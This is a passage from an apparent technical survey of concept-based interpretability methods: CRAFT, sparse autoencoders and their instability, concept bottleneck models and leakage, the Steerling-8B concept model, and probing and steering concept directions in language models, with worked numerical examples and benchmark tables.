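ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, although a piece of a photograph can show both fur and grass. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid this with non-negative matrix factorisation. They take images that the model assigns to a class, including ones it gets wrong, and cut random crops from them. They then approximate the table of activations A, with one row per crop, as

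A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose the direction for grass is (2, 0, 1) and the one for fur is (0, 1, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 5) then contains 2 of grass and 3 of fur, because (4, 0, 2) + (0, 3, 3) = (4, 3, 5). Because no entry in U or W is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. The solution is generally not unique, and the user has to choose the number of concepts.

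Late layers often merge several concepts into one. When a concept looks confusing, Fel and colleagues take the 10 percent of crops where it is most present and repeat the factorisation on their activations from an earlier layer. In a survey, about three quarters of participants thought a crop fitted the resulting sub-concept better than the original concept.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the output varies. The total Sobol index of a concept is the share of this variation that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts stayed fixed. If the zebra logit is twice the number drawn for stripes plus the number drawn for grass, the index is 0.8 for stripes and 0.2 for grass. The index covers the removal of a concept, so it can detect that stripes matter even when the logit has levelled off and a small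 step along a CAV would barely change it. But it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices changed the output faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the model's answers on new images. On their measure, a value of 1 means participants predicted the answers as well as people who saw no explanations.

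| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best saliency method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a great deal with the first task, where the model had a bias that participants could discover. On the second task, it helped only slightly more than saliency maps. On the fox task, where the model's failures were complex, participants did worse with concepts than with no explanation.

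### Why single units mix concepts, and what sparse autoencoders do about it

Studying one unit at a time often doesn't isolate a single concept, because many units are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that there are more useful concepts than units, so the network represents concepts as overlapping directions across many units. The overlap usually causes little confusion, because only a few concepts are present in any one input.

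Suppose a layer has two units, and cats move its activations along (0.8, 0.6), cars along (0.8, −0.6) and horses along (0, 1). The first unit responds equally to cats and cars, so on its own it looks like a strange mixture, but each of the three concepts has its own direction.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found support for this in an early layer of an image network. They measured how similar each unit's most activating images were to one another, then did the same for directions found by clustering. The directions scored higher, but clustering looks for groups of similar activations, so the measure somewhat favours them. Some apparent mixtures may also be single concepts that nobody has recognised. For example, the unit for fox faces and car fronts may detect pointiness.

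A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions automatically. It has two parts. The encoder turns a vector of activations h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, none of them negative, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, usually scaled to length 1, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

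‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features at once.

In the two-unit layer, the activations (1.6, 1.2) equal 2 of "cat", or 1 of "cat" plus 1 of "car" plus 1.2 of "horse". Both reconstructions are perfect, but with α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.20 for the first and 0.32 for the second, so the explanation with one feature scores better. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strongly features are present, because lowering "cat" from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of only 0.0025 and reduces the penalty by 0.005. TopK versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features for each input.

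ACE and CRAFT usually explain one class, whereas an SAE trains on activations from a large body of text or images, without reference to a task. Its objective rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether people can understand the features and whether the features affect the output much, including by comparing them with directions fit to labelled examples.

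### Whether a second run finds the same features

If an SAE finds the model's own concepts, training it again from a different random start should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, giving each run the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared on the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30 percent on the larger Llama 3 8B, where the SAE had about 131,000 features. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or letting more of them be active at once reduced it.

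Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. The average was about 75 percent, but most features recurred in either almost every run or almost none. Removing a given number of the recurring features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

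The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often use different directions to describe the same region. This resembles the choice between the pair s and g and the pair s + g and s − g. The sparsity penalty should settle that choice when concepts rarely occur together, but it may not when several descriptions are about equally sparse.

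Stability also depends heavily on how many features are active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three settings on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. The share of features that recurred in both other runs was 64 percent with 64 active at once, 56 percent with 128, and only 3 percent with 256. With 256 active, most features hardly ever became active, but even among the rest, only about 16 percent were stable. Lim and colleagues could use statistics from a single run to predict fairly well which features would recur. Contrary to their expectation, features with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones.

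A good reconstruction does not guarantee stable features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). On the model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, but only 2 percent of the features strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

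These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different models and different rules for a match. Together, though, they are strong evidence against treating one SAE's features as a list of the model's concepts. Paulo and Belrose instead call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition", which seems right. A feature from a single run can still suggest that a model relies on, say, hospital tags, which an experiment on the inputs can then test.

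### Naming what the methods find

Even a stable feature has to be named. A person or a language model usually looks at the inputs that activate it most and chooses a familiar word. This adds another source of error, since the word may be broader or narrower than the feature.

Hewitt and colleagues grant that "sentiment neuron" is not a bad label at first glance for the unit that roughly tracks a text's tone. But the label also implies that the unit would respond correctly to sarcasm, polite criticism, and sad passages in a book the reviewer loved. The correlation they cite comes from one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and doesn't establish any of this.

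One concept from Yeh and colleagues' study of film reviews shows how imprecise such a label can be. They described a classifier with four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, which together had a completeness of 0.97. The most common words in one of the positive concepts included "like", "love" and "good", but also "movies", "see" and "character". Its closest passages included one about a character who "has a crush", and Yeh and colleagues thought it seemed to concern the plot more than praise. Adding passages from this concept to reviews raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.594, so "positive sentiment" describes the concept's effect on the prediction but not what the concept responds to.

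The images that activate a unit most strongly can also be unrepresentative. In simulated tests by Klindt and colleagues, a program used a unit's top images to predict which of two other images would activate it more. The program became less accurate as the activations of those two images moved further from the unit's extremes. A name based on the top ten images may therefore poorly describe the images that activate the unit moderately, which are much more common.

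SAEs have too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and then test them. Paulo and Belrose scored each description by how well it distinguished 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. This test can detect wrong descriptions more easily than overly broad ones. If a feature responds only to praise for actors, the description "positive sentiment" will still score well unless the inactive passages include praise for something else.

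A feature can have a good description and still not turn up in another run. Paulo and Belrose found a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest counterpart in a second SAE was almost unrelated. Features that are stable across runs do get better descriptions on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable features as among unstable ones. They also found the word "substring" in 39 percent of descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. The word "phrase" was more common for stable features, at 32 percent compared with 4 percent.

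Gerasimov and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can still yield plausible descriptions. Such a model has learned no concepts, so the patterns must come from the text or the way the model is built. Running the same naming procedure on an untrained copy would show how many convincing names to expect even without learned concepts.

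Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had better description scores than the 500-million-token reference. Training on activations chosen to be as varied as possible gave better description scores than training on randomly chosen ones in 79 percent of comparisons, although random selection generally gave better reconstructions. Choosing an SAE by its description scores could therefore produce features that are easier to name but represent the model less accurately.

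## Building networks that predict through named concepts

Designers choose the concepts for a concept bottleneck model before training. The network learns to predict those concepts from the input and then to predict the answer from the concepts alone. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its features first, and people look for names for them afterwards.

Researchers used similar systems for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a paper Kim co-wrote.

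### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model applies two functions in sequence. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of concept values ĉ, and the second, f, turns that list into an answer ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

To build one from an ordinary network, a developer resizes a layer so that it has one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match its concept. The training examples therefore need labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

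- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

With a very small λ, the joint model is practically an ordinary network, because errors in the concepts cost it almost nothing.

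### Knee X-rays and birds

In the first experiment, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the second, it sorted 11,788 photographs into 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, and the bird errors are the share of wrong predictions.

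| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The standard network has no concept units, so its concept errors are measured with linear probes fitted to its activations. These errors are clearly higher than those of networks trained on the concepts, which is a good argument for such training if one knows in advance which concepts matter.

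The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. It did reduce accuracy on the bird task, by more than the table suggests. Koh and colleagues also trained a network on the same concept labels without forcing its answer through the concepts, and its error on bird species was only 16.2 percent. Training on the labels improved accuracy, but the bottleneck reduced it by a larger amount.

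A bottleneck can also reduce the errors that misleading cues cause. When Koh and colleagues gave each species its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the standard network had an error of 62.7 percent and the joint model 48.2 percent. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds and is less tied to any one of them.

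### Correcting a concept

The main attraction of the design is that a person can overrule the model on a concept. Suppose the final layer computes

severity = 0.3 + 1.2 × narrowing + 1.0 × spur + 0.4 × calcification,

and the model predicts 0.9 for narrowing, 0.8 for a spur and 0.1 for calcification. The severity is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.8 + 0.04 = 2.22. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and sets its value to 0. The severity drops to 1.42. In a linear layer, the change is always the concept's weight times the size of the correction, here 1.0 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.8.

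Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concept values with the labeled ones. On the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, accuracy improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. The bird results are optimistic because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels and assumed that experts never make mistakes.

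How much corrections help depends on how the model was trained. The independent model had the lowest knee error once all ten concepts were correct, since its final part had learned from true concept labels. In a joint model with a small λ, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when the final part was a single linear layer, as in the example above, than when it had three layers, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

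### Leakage

A joint model can get worse after a correction because its concept values may encode information other than the named concept. Suppose a model predicts 0.51 for "bone spur" whenever a knee is severely arthritic and 0.49 whenever it isn't. As probabilities of a spur, both values are close to even odds. But if the final layer computes 1,000 × (spur − 0.5), they become scores of +10 and −10, and the model grades every knee correctly. When a doctor finds no spur in a severely arthritic knee and sets the value to 0, the score becomes −500 and the correct grade becomes wrong.

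This is called leakage, and Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found strong evidence of it in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained knee models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from that concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models trained with one concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 with all ten concepts. The single concept unit evidently carried much of the model's information about the grade, whichever concept it was labeled with.

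Margeloiu and colleagues found no such gap in the independent and sequential models, whose concept units learn without using the answer. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. Their task was to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent and should have been useless. A sequential model still reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predicted concept probabilities varied with the digit's shape, and the second network learned to use that variation.

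They then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images. With 100 of these concepts, the true yes-or-no values gave 78 percent accuracy in telling odd digits from even ones, while the predicted probabilities gave 92 percent. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck's concepts are the right ones for the task, especially if there are many of them.

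Leakage also hides gaps in the list of concepts. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign, but otherwise one can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75 percent. Joint models with a small enough λ exceeded 90 percent by encoding information about the third number in the units for the other two.

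One remedy is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final layer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back down to about 50 percent on tasks where the concepts were unrelated to the answer. Rounding would not help with 0.51 and 0.49, which become 1 and 0, but the rounded values would at least indicate definitely whether spurs are present, which a doctor can check. Rounding also removes the difference between confident and doubtful predictions, so the final layer can no longer use it.

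*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) goes further and treats rounded concepts as free of leakage by definition if they are also learned separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, since even their random yes-or-no concepts carried information about the digits. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Rounding limits each value to yes or no, but it can't ensure that a pattern of 100 such values means what the concepts' names suggest.

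A unit can also predict its concept from the wrong evidence. In saliency maps by Margeloiu and colleagues, the unit for "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and the unit for "leg colour" did not respond to the leg. Saliency maps are unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge, but the bird labels make this behaviour plausible. If every bird of a species has the same label for leg colour, a model can predict leg colour by recognising the species. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that models could predict a concept such as bill length without relying on that part of the bird.

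Another check is to set concepts to wrong values on purpose, which should make a model worse if it relies on them. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applies this test to concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. On the bird data, these models improved less with correct values than ordinary bottlenecks did, and wrong values hurt them less than they hurt the paper's own design. The extra capacity of each vector seems to let information bypass the named concept.

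### Avoiding the cost of labels

Labelling 112 attributes in 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million judgements, and more specialised tasks require experts. One way to reduce this work is to convert a trained network into one that predicts through named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) explain that early conversions either used CAVs, which still require labelled examples, or relied on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CAVs also work only if the network has already learned the concepts, and the high probe errors in the knee and bird experiments suggest that it often hasn't.

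*AnyBottle* (2026) avoids labels by starting from a pool of unnamed features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. It repeatedly adds the feature that best explains where the bottleneck still fails, using an ordinary classifier on the same network as a guide. The model can stop after a few concepts on easy inputs and use more on hard ones. On six image datasets and two text datasets, its accuracy stayed close to the ordinary classifier's, and it used fewer concepts than other label-free methods. But the features are again named only after they are found, with the problems that involves.

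A language model can also propose the concepts. In the usual procedure, described in *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), a language model lists concepts for the task, CLIP converts each phrase and each image into a vector, and the similarity between the two vectors serves as the concept's value. This takes little human work, but the value measures how well a phrase matches the whole image, not whether the concept is present. According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), such values are often noisy, with many concepts active at once, which makes effective correction "nearly impossible".

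*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested corrections on synthetic pictures of robots, including with concepts written by a language model. With those concepts, corrections lowered accuracy, and they lowered it by a similar amount even when they only repeated the network's own answers. In one common design, a correction replaces the concept's exact score with a standard high or low value. The drop therefore probably comes from losing the exact score, which suggests that the final layer relied on more than whether the concept was present.

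*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports better results with a bottleneck made of text. The model captions the image, and a text classifier predicts the answer from that caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. On a set of flower photographs, for instance, it rose from 60.6 to 72.8 percent. But the researchers took the added concept from the correct class, so each edit contained a hint about the answer. A user who doesn't know the answer would probably gain less.

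### Adding an unnamed channel

If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer can add unnamed units to capture what the concepts miss. This recovers accuracy but makes correcting a concept less effective. Suppose the final layer adds 0.5 × spur to the output of an unnamed unit, and that unit has also learned to contribute 0.5 whenever it detects a spur. A doctor who changes "spur" from 1 to 0 then removes only half of the spur's influence.

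The unnamed units also don't reliably represent the missing concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one unnamed unit to their three-number model, it didn't consistently represent the third number, and in some runs it contained information about the other two.

Sun and colleagues reduced this overlap with adversarial training. They trained a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, and trained those units to make it fail. They added a bottleneck of this kind to the language model Llama 3 8B, using each dataset's categories as the concepts. They then set one concept to a high value and used a separate classifier to check whether the generated text belonged to that category.

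| Dataset | Success without adversarial training | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| News | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.21 | 0.76 |

This is a large improvement, but the concepts were very broad, such as "sport" or "positive review". The text also became somewhat less fluent on three of the four datasets. On Yelp reviews, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because perplexity can rise to around 500 when text is not fluent.

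Their text classifiers have no unnamed channel and still perform about as well as ordinary ones, with 94.1 percent accuracy on film reviews compared with 94.6. But their method for cleaning up the concept labels uses the correct class labels. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and the method then sets a concept's training value to zero in every text from another class. A negative review that praises the lobster but complains about the price counts as not mentioning "amazing flavours". This step raised accuracy on film reviews from 90.1 to 94.1 percent, but it also trains the concept units to predict the class, which is close to building in leakage.

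### A language model with 33,000 concepts

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), a post from February, the company Guide Labs released a language model of that name with about eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They used an automated system to label more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its activations h into three parts:

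h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The output layer is linear, so the score of every possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts. The sum is exact partly because the residual is whatever the other two parts leave over. Unlike the original bottleneck, this design does not force information through the named concepts. Whether the split is informative depends on how much the named part contributes to the prediction and whether its values represent the concepts they are named after.

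Madsen and colleagues encourage this during training by randomly dropping the residual, sometimes replacing predicted concepts with their labels to limit leakage, and penalising correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Mahinpei and colleagues had found that removing correlations was not enough in an earlier design, because two uncorrelated values can still share information. This may be less of a problem here, because the layer that takes the two parts as input is linear.

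Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average benchmark result of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate how the concepts affect performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as the models grew, while larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

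An outside test of corrections was much less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. Among 132 hazardous cases written by a physician, it found 47 and missed 85. They then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. The best of their main settings corrected 17 of the missed cases but made 25 of the correct ones wrong. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, a result not significantly different from that of the targeted changes.

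That best setting switched the hazard concepts off. If those concepts meant what the researchers assumed, switching them off should have made the model miss more hazards, so the changes look more like the effect of a general disturbance. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since the model's original answers involved random sampling. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but Madsen and colleagues drew them from web text, code, mathematics and academic prose, so the concepts may not have suited the task.

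The test also differs from the knee experiment, where the simulated radiologist replaced a wrong value with the right one for that patient. Basu and colleagues chose their concepts statistically and set them to preset values, without knowing which of them the model had got wrong. Their result is good evidence against that way of repairing errors, but it doesn't show whether a doctor who corrected individual concepts in Steerling-8B would do better.

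## Concept directions in large language models

Steerling-8B's developers had to choose its concepts before they trained it. In a language model that is already trained, researchers can instead fit a direction in its activations to each concept, much as TCAV does for image models.

### From example images to example prompts

A language model splits text into tokens and computes a vector of activations for each token in every layer. Researchers can then find a concept's direction the same way they find a CAV, using contrasting texts instead of images. In the simplest version, which Atticus Geiger describes in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, they average the activations for angry texts and for calm texts, then subtract one average from the other. This method corresponds to the pattern-CAV. Researchers can also use a linear probe, which corresponds to an ordinary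 CAV.

With text, researchers also have to choose which token's activations to use. The models discussed here process text from left to right, so the activations at a token reflect only the text up to that point. In "The bank raised its rates" and "The bank was muddy", the activations at "bank" are identical, so a probe there can't distinguish the two meanings. Many researchers therefore use the last token. Others score every token and take the average or the highest score. In a 2025 project on detecting harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that taking the highest score generally worked best, although using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well.

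*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that appending a short classification instruction to the user's message, and reading the activations at the end of the instruction, consistently improves the detection of malicious inputs. Even an instruction with placeholder classes helped. With the instruction added, the probe is partly reading the model's response to it, which the model might not have computed otherwise.

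### Reading a concept and steering with it

Let h be the activation vector at one token and w the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Reading the concept means computing

score = w · h,

which a probe usually converts into a probability. Steering means replacing the activations with

h′ = h + αw

while the model writes, where α sets the strength of the push.

Suppose a layer has two units, with average activations of (3, 1) for angry texts and (1, 1) for calm ones. The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives w = (1, 0). A new text with activations (2.5, 4) gets an anger score of 2.5. Steering with α = 2 changes its activations to (4.5, 4), which the later layers take as input.

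Reading works if the score is higher when the concept is present, whatever the reason, but steering works only if the later layers respond to the push as intended. A probe may tilt its direction to cancel unrelated variation, as in the earlier brightness example, and still read the concept perfectly, though pushing along that direction may not steer the model as intended. Conversely, if a unit makes the model write angrily but is almost never active on ordinary text, pushing it will steer the model, but reading it will detect almost nothing.

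In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance at detecting concepts can differ from performance at steering with them. They tested 500 concepts in two layers of each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the training set had 72 texts that expressed it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that the Gemma model wrote without being asked to include it. The detection test added harder negative examples, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

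The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection figures are AUROC values, for which guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both uses) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
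| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well. This fits what Pahde and colleagues found for images.

The difference of means gives a better direction, but it is also far behind prompting. One reason is that, with every steering method, the answers became less relevant to the instruction as the steering strength increased. ReFT-r1 does much better because its training rewards a direction both for detecting the concept and for making the model produce the right text.

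A classifier that only counted words, without using any activations, scored 0.914 on concept detection. Wu and colleagues explain that it exploits statistical regularities in text written by language models. A score of 0.94 on such text is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept in any sense deeper than these regularities.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap for hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. Probes could detect them, but steering failed to correct them in all seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output was at least competitive with probes for detecting hallucinations. However, probes can flag a hallucination before the model has written anything.

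### Supervised directions and sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a large set of ready-made directions, which could let researchers pick a feature for a concept instead of collecting examples. In *AxBench*, choosing features by their automatic labels worked poorly. Using labelled texts to choose them raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

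Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the features are better than this result suggests. They used posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tested them with the *AxBench* ratings. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

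The two results aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts, used more responses to choose the steering strength, and kept only the features that matched a tag well. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on those from *AxBench*. They showed that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but because of how they selected features, their results don't establish whether it has a good feature for the particular concept a user has in mind.

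The evidence against SAEs is more extensive for reading concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They expected SAE features to help most in difficult conditions, so they also tried training sets as small as two examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test inputs unlike the training data.

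For small and unbalanced training sets, they tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would help. They used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, picked again with SAE probes included, and compared the results on test data. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement. With wrong labels or changed inputs, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. Under normal conditions, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2 percent of the tasks.

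In one failure, the SAE probe detected the phrase "living room" using a feature that reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. The feature was not active on the French phrase, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

The result also depended on the baseline. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that used every token in the prompt beat ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6 percent of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use every token too, the share fell to 8.7 percent.

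Smith and colleagues also hoped that SAE features would transfer better to new data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless ones that looked harmful. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and probes using about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap.

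Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on activations that the SAE had reconstructed. It did significantly worse on the new data than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. They note that the model may instead have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the ordinary probe may combine many smaller concepts. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs.

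Such losses can occur even when the reconstruction is good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs tested on synthetic data with known features recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Researchers who still work on SAEs can reply that in these comparisons the user already has a named concept and labelled examples, which is when an unsupervised method is least useful. Geiger, a co-author of *AxBench*, grants that SAEs might find a feature nobody has thought of. But he argues that anyone who can say what a feature should do can also collect the data to train a better feature.

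The work that produced the negative results also gives some support to the SAE researchers' view. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they corrected this before training the final probes. They point out that the correction may have helped the linear probes they were comparing with SAEs.

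Kantamneni and colleagues discovered through an SAE feature that, in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Another feature exposed sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. They then found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems, and concluded that SAEs had no special advantage here.

That is fair as a claim about what each method can reveal in principle, but Kantamneni and colleagues noticed both problems through the SAE and checked the simpler method afterwards, when they knew what to look for. A better test would give two teams the same flawed dataset, with one team using SAE features and the other using ordinary probes, and compare what they found and how long it took. Kantamneni and colleagues do acknowledge one theoretical advantage of an SAE probe, which is that it breaks down into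 several features that can be inspected separately, while an ordinary classifier provides a single direction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also accepts that a future form of SAE might be useful.

### Whether concepts are directions

Reading and steering with a single vector assume that the model encodes the concept as a direction. The general version of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims:

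- Every concept a language model represents lies along a one-dimensional line.
- Each activation vector is a sum of a small number of these concepts.

Much evidence suggests that many concepts fit this description. Engels and colleagues cite studies that found directions for the state of an Othello board, the truth of a statement, latitude and longitude, and people's years of birth and death. The models arranged these properties along lines even though they were trained only to predict the next token.

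Those findings are mostly about reading concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen's result is stronger in one respect because it connects reading with steering. When they dropped the step that measured a feature's effect on the output, and matched features to tags only by when the features were active, the features still steered almost as well. A direction that is active when people discuss baseball, for example, also makes the model write about baseball. This would be surprising if the direction only correlated with the topic and the later layers did not use it. But these were popular discussion topics, and more abstract concepts could behave differently.

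Engels and colleagues dispute only the first claim, that every concept is one-dimensional. They grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. In both models, SAEs revealed a structure that a probe for "Monday" would not have shown.

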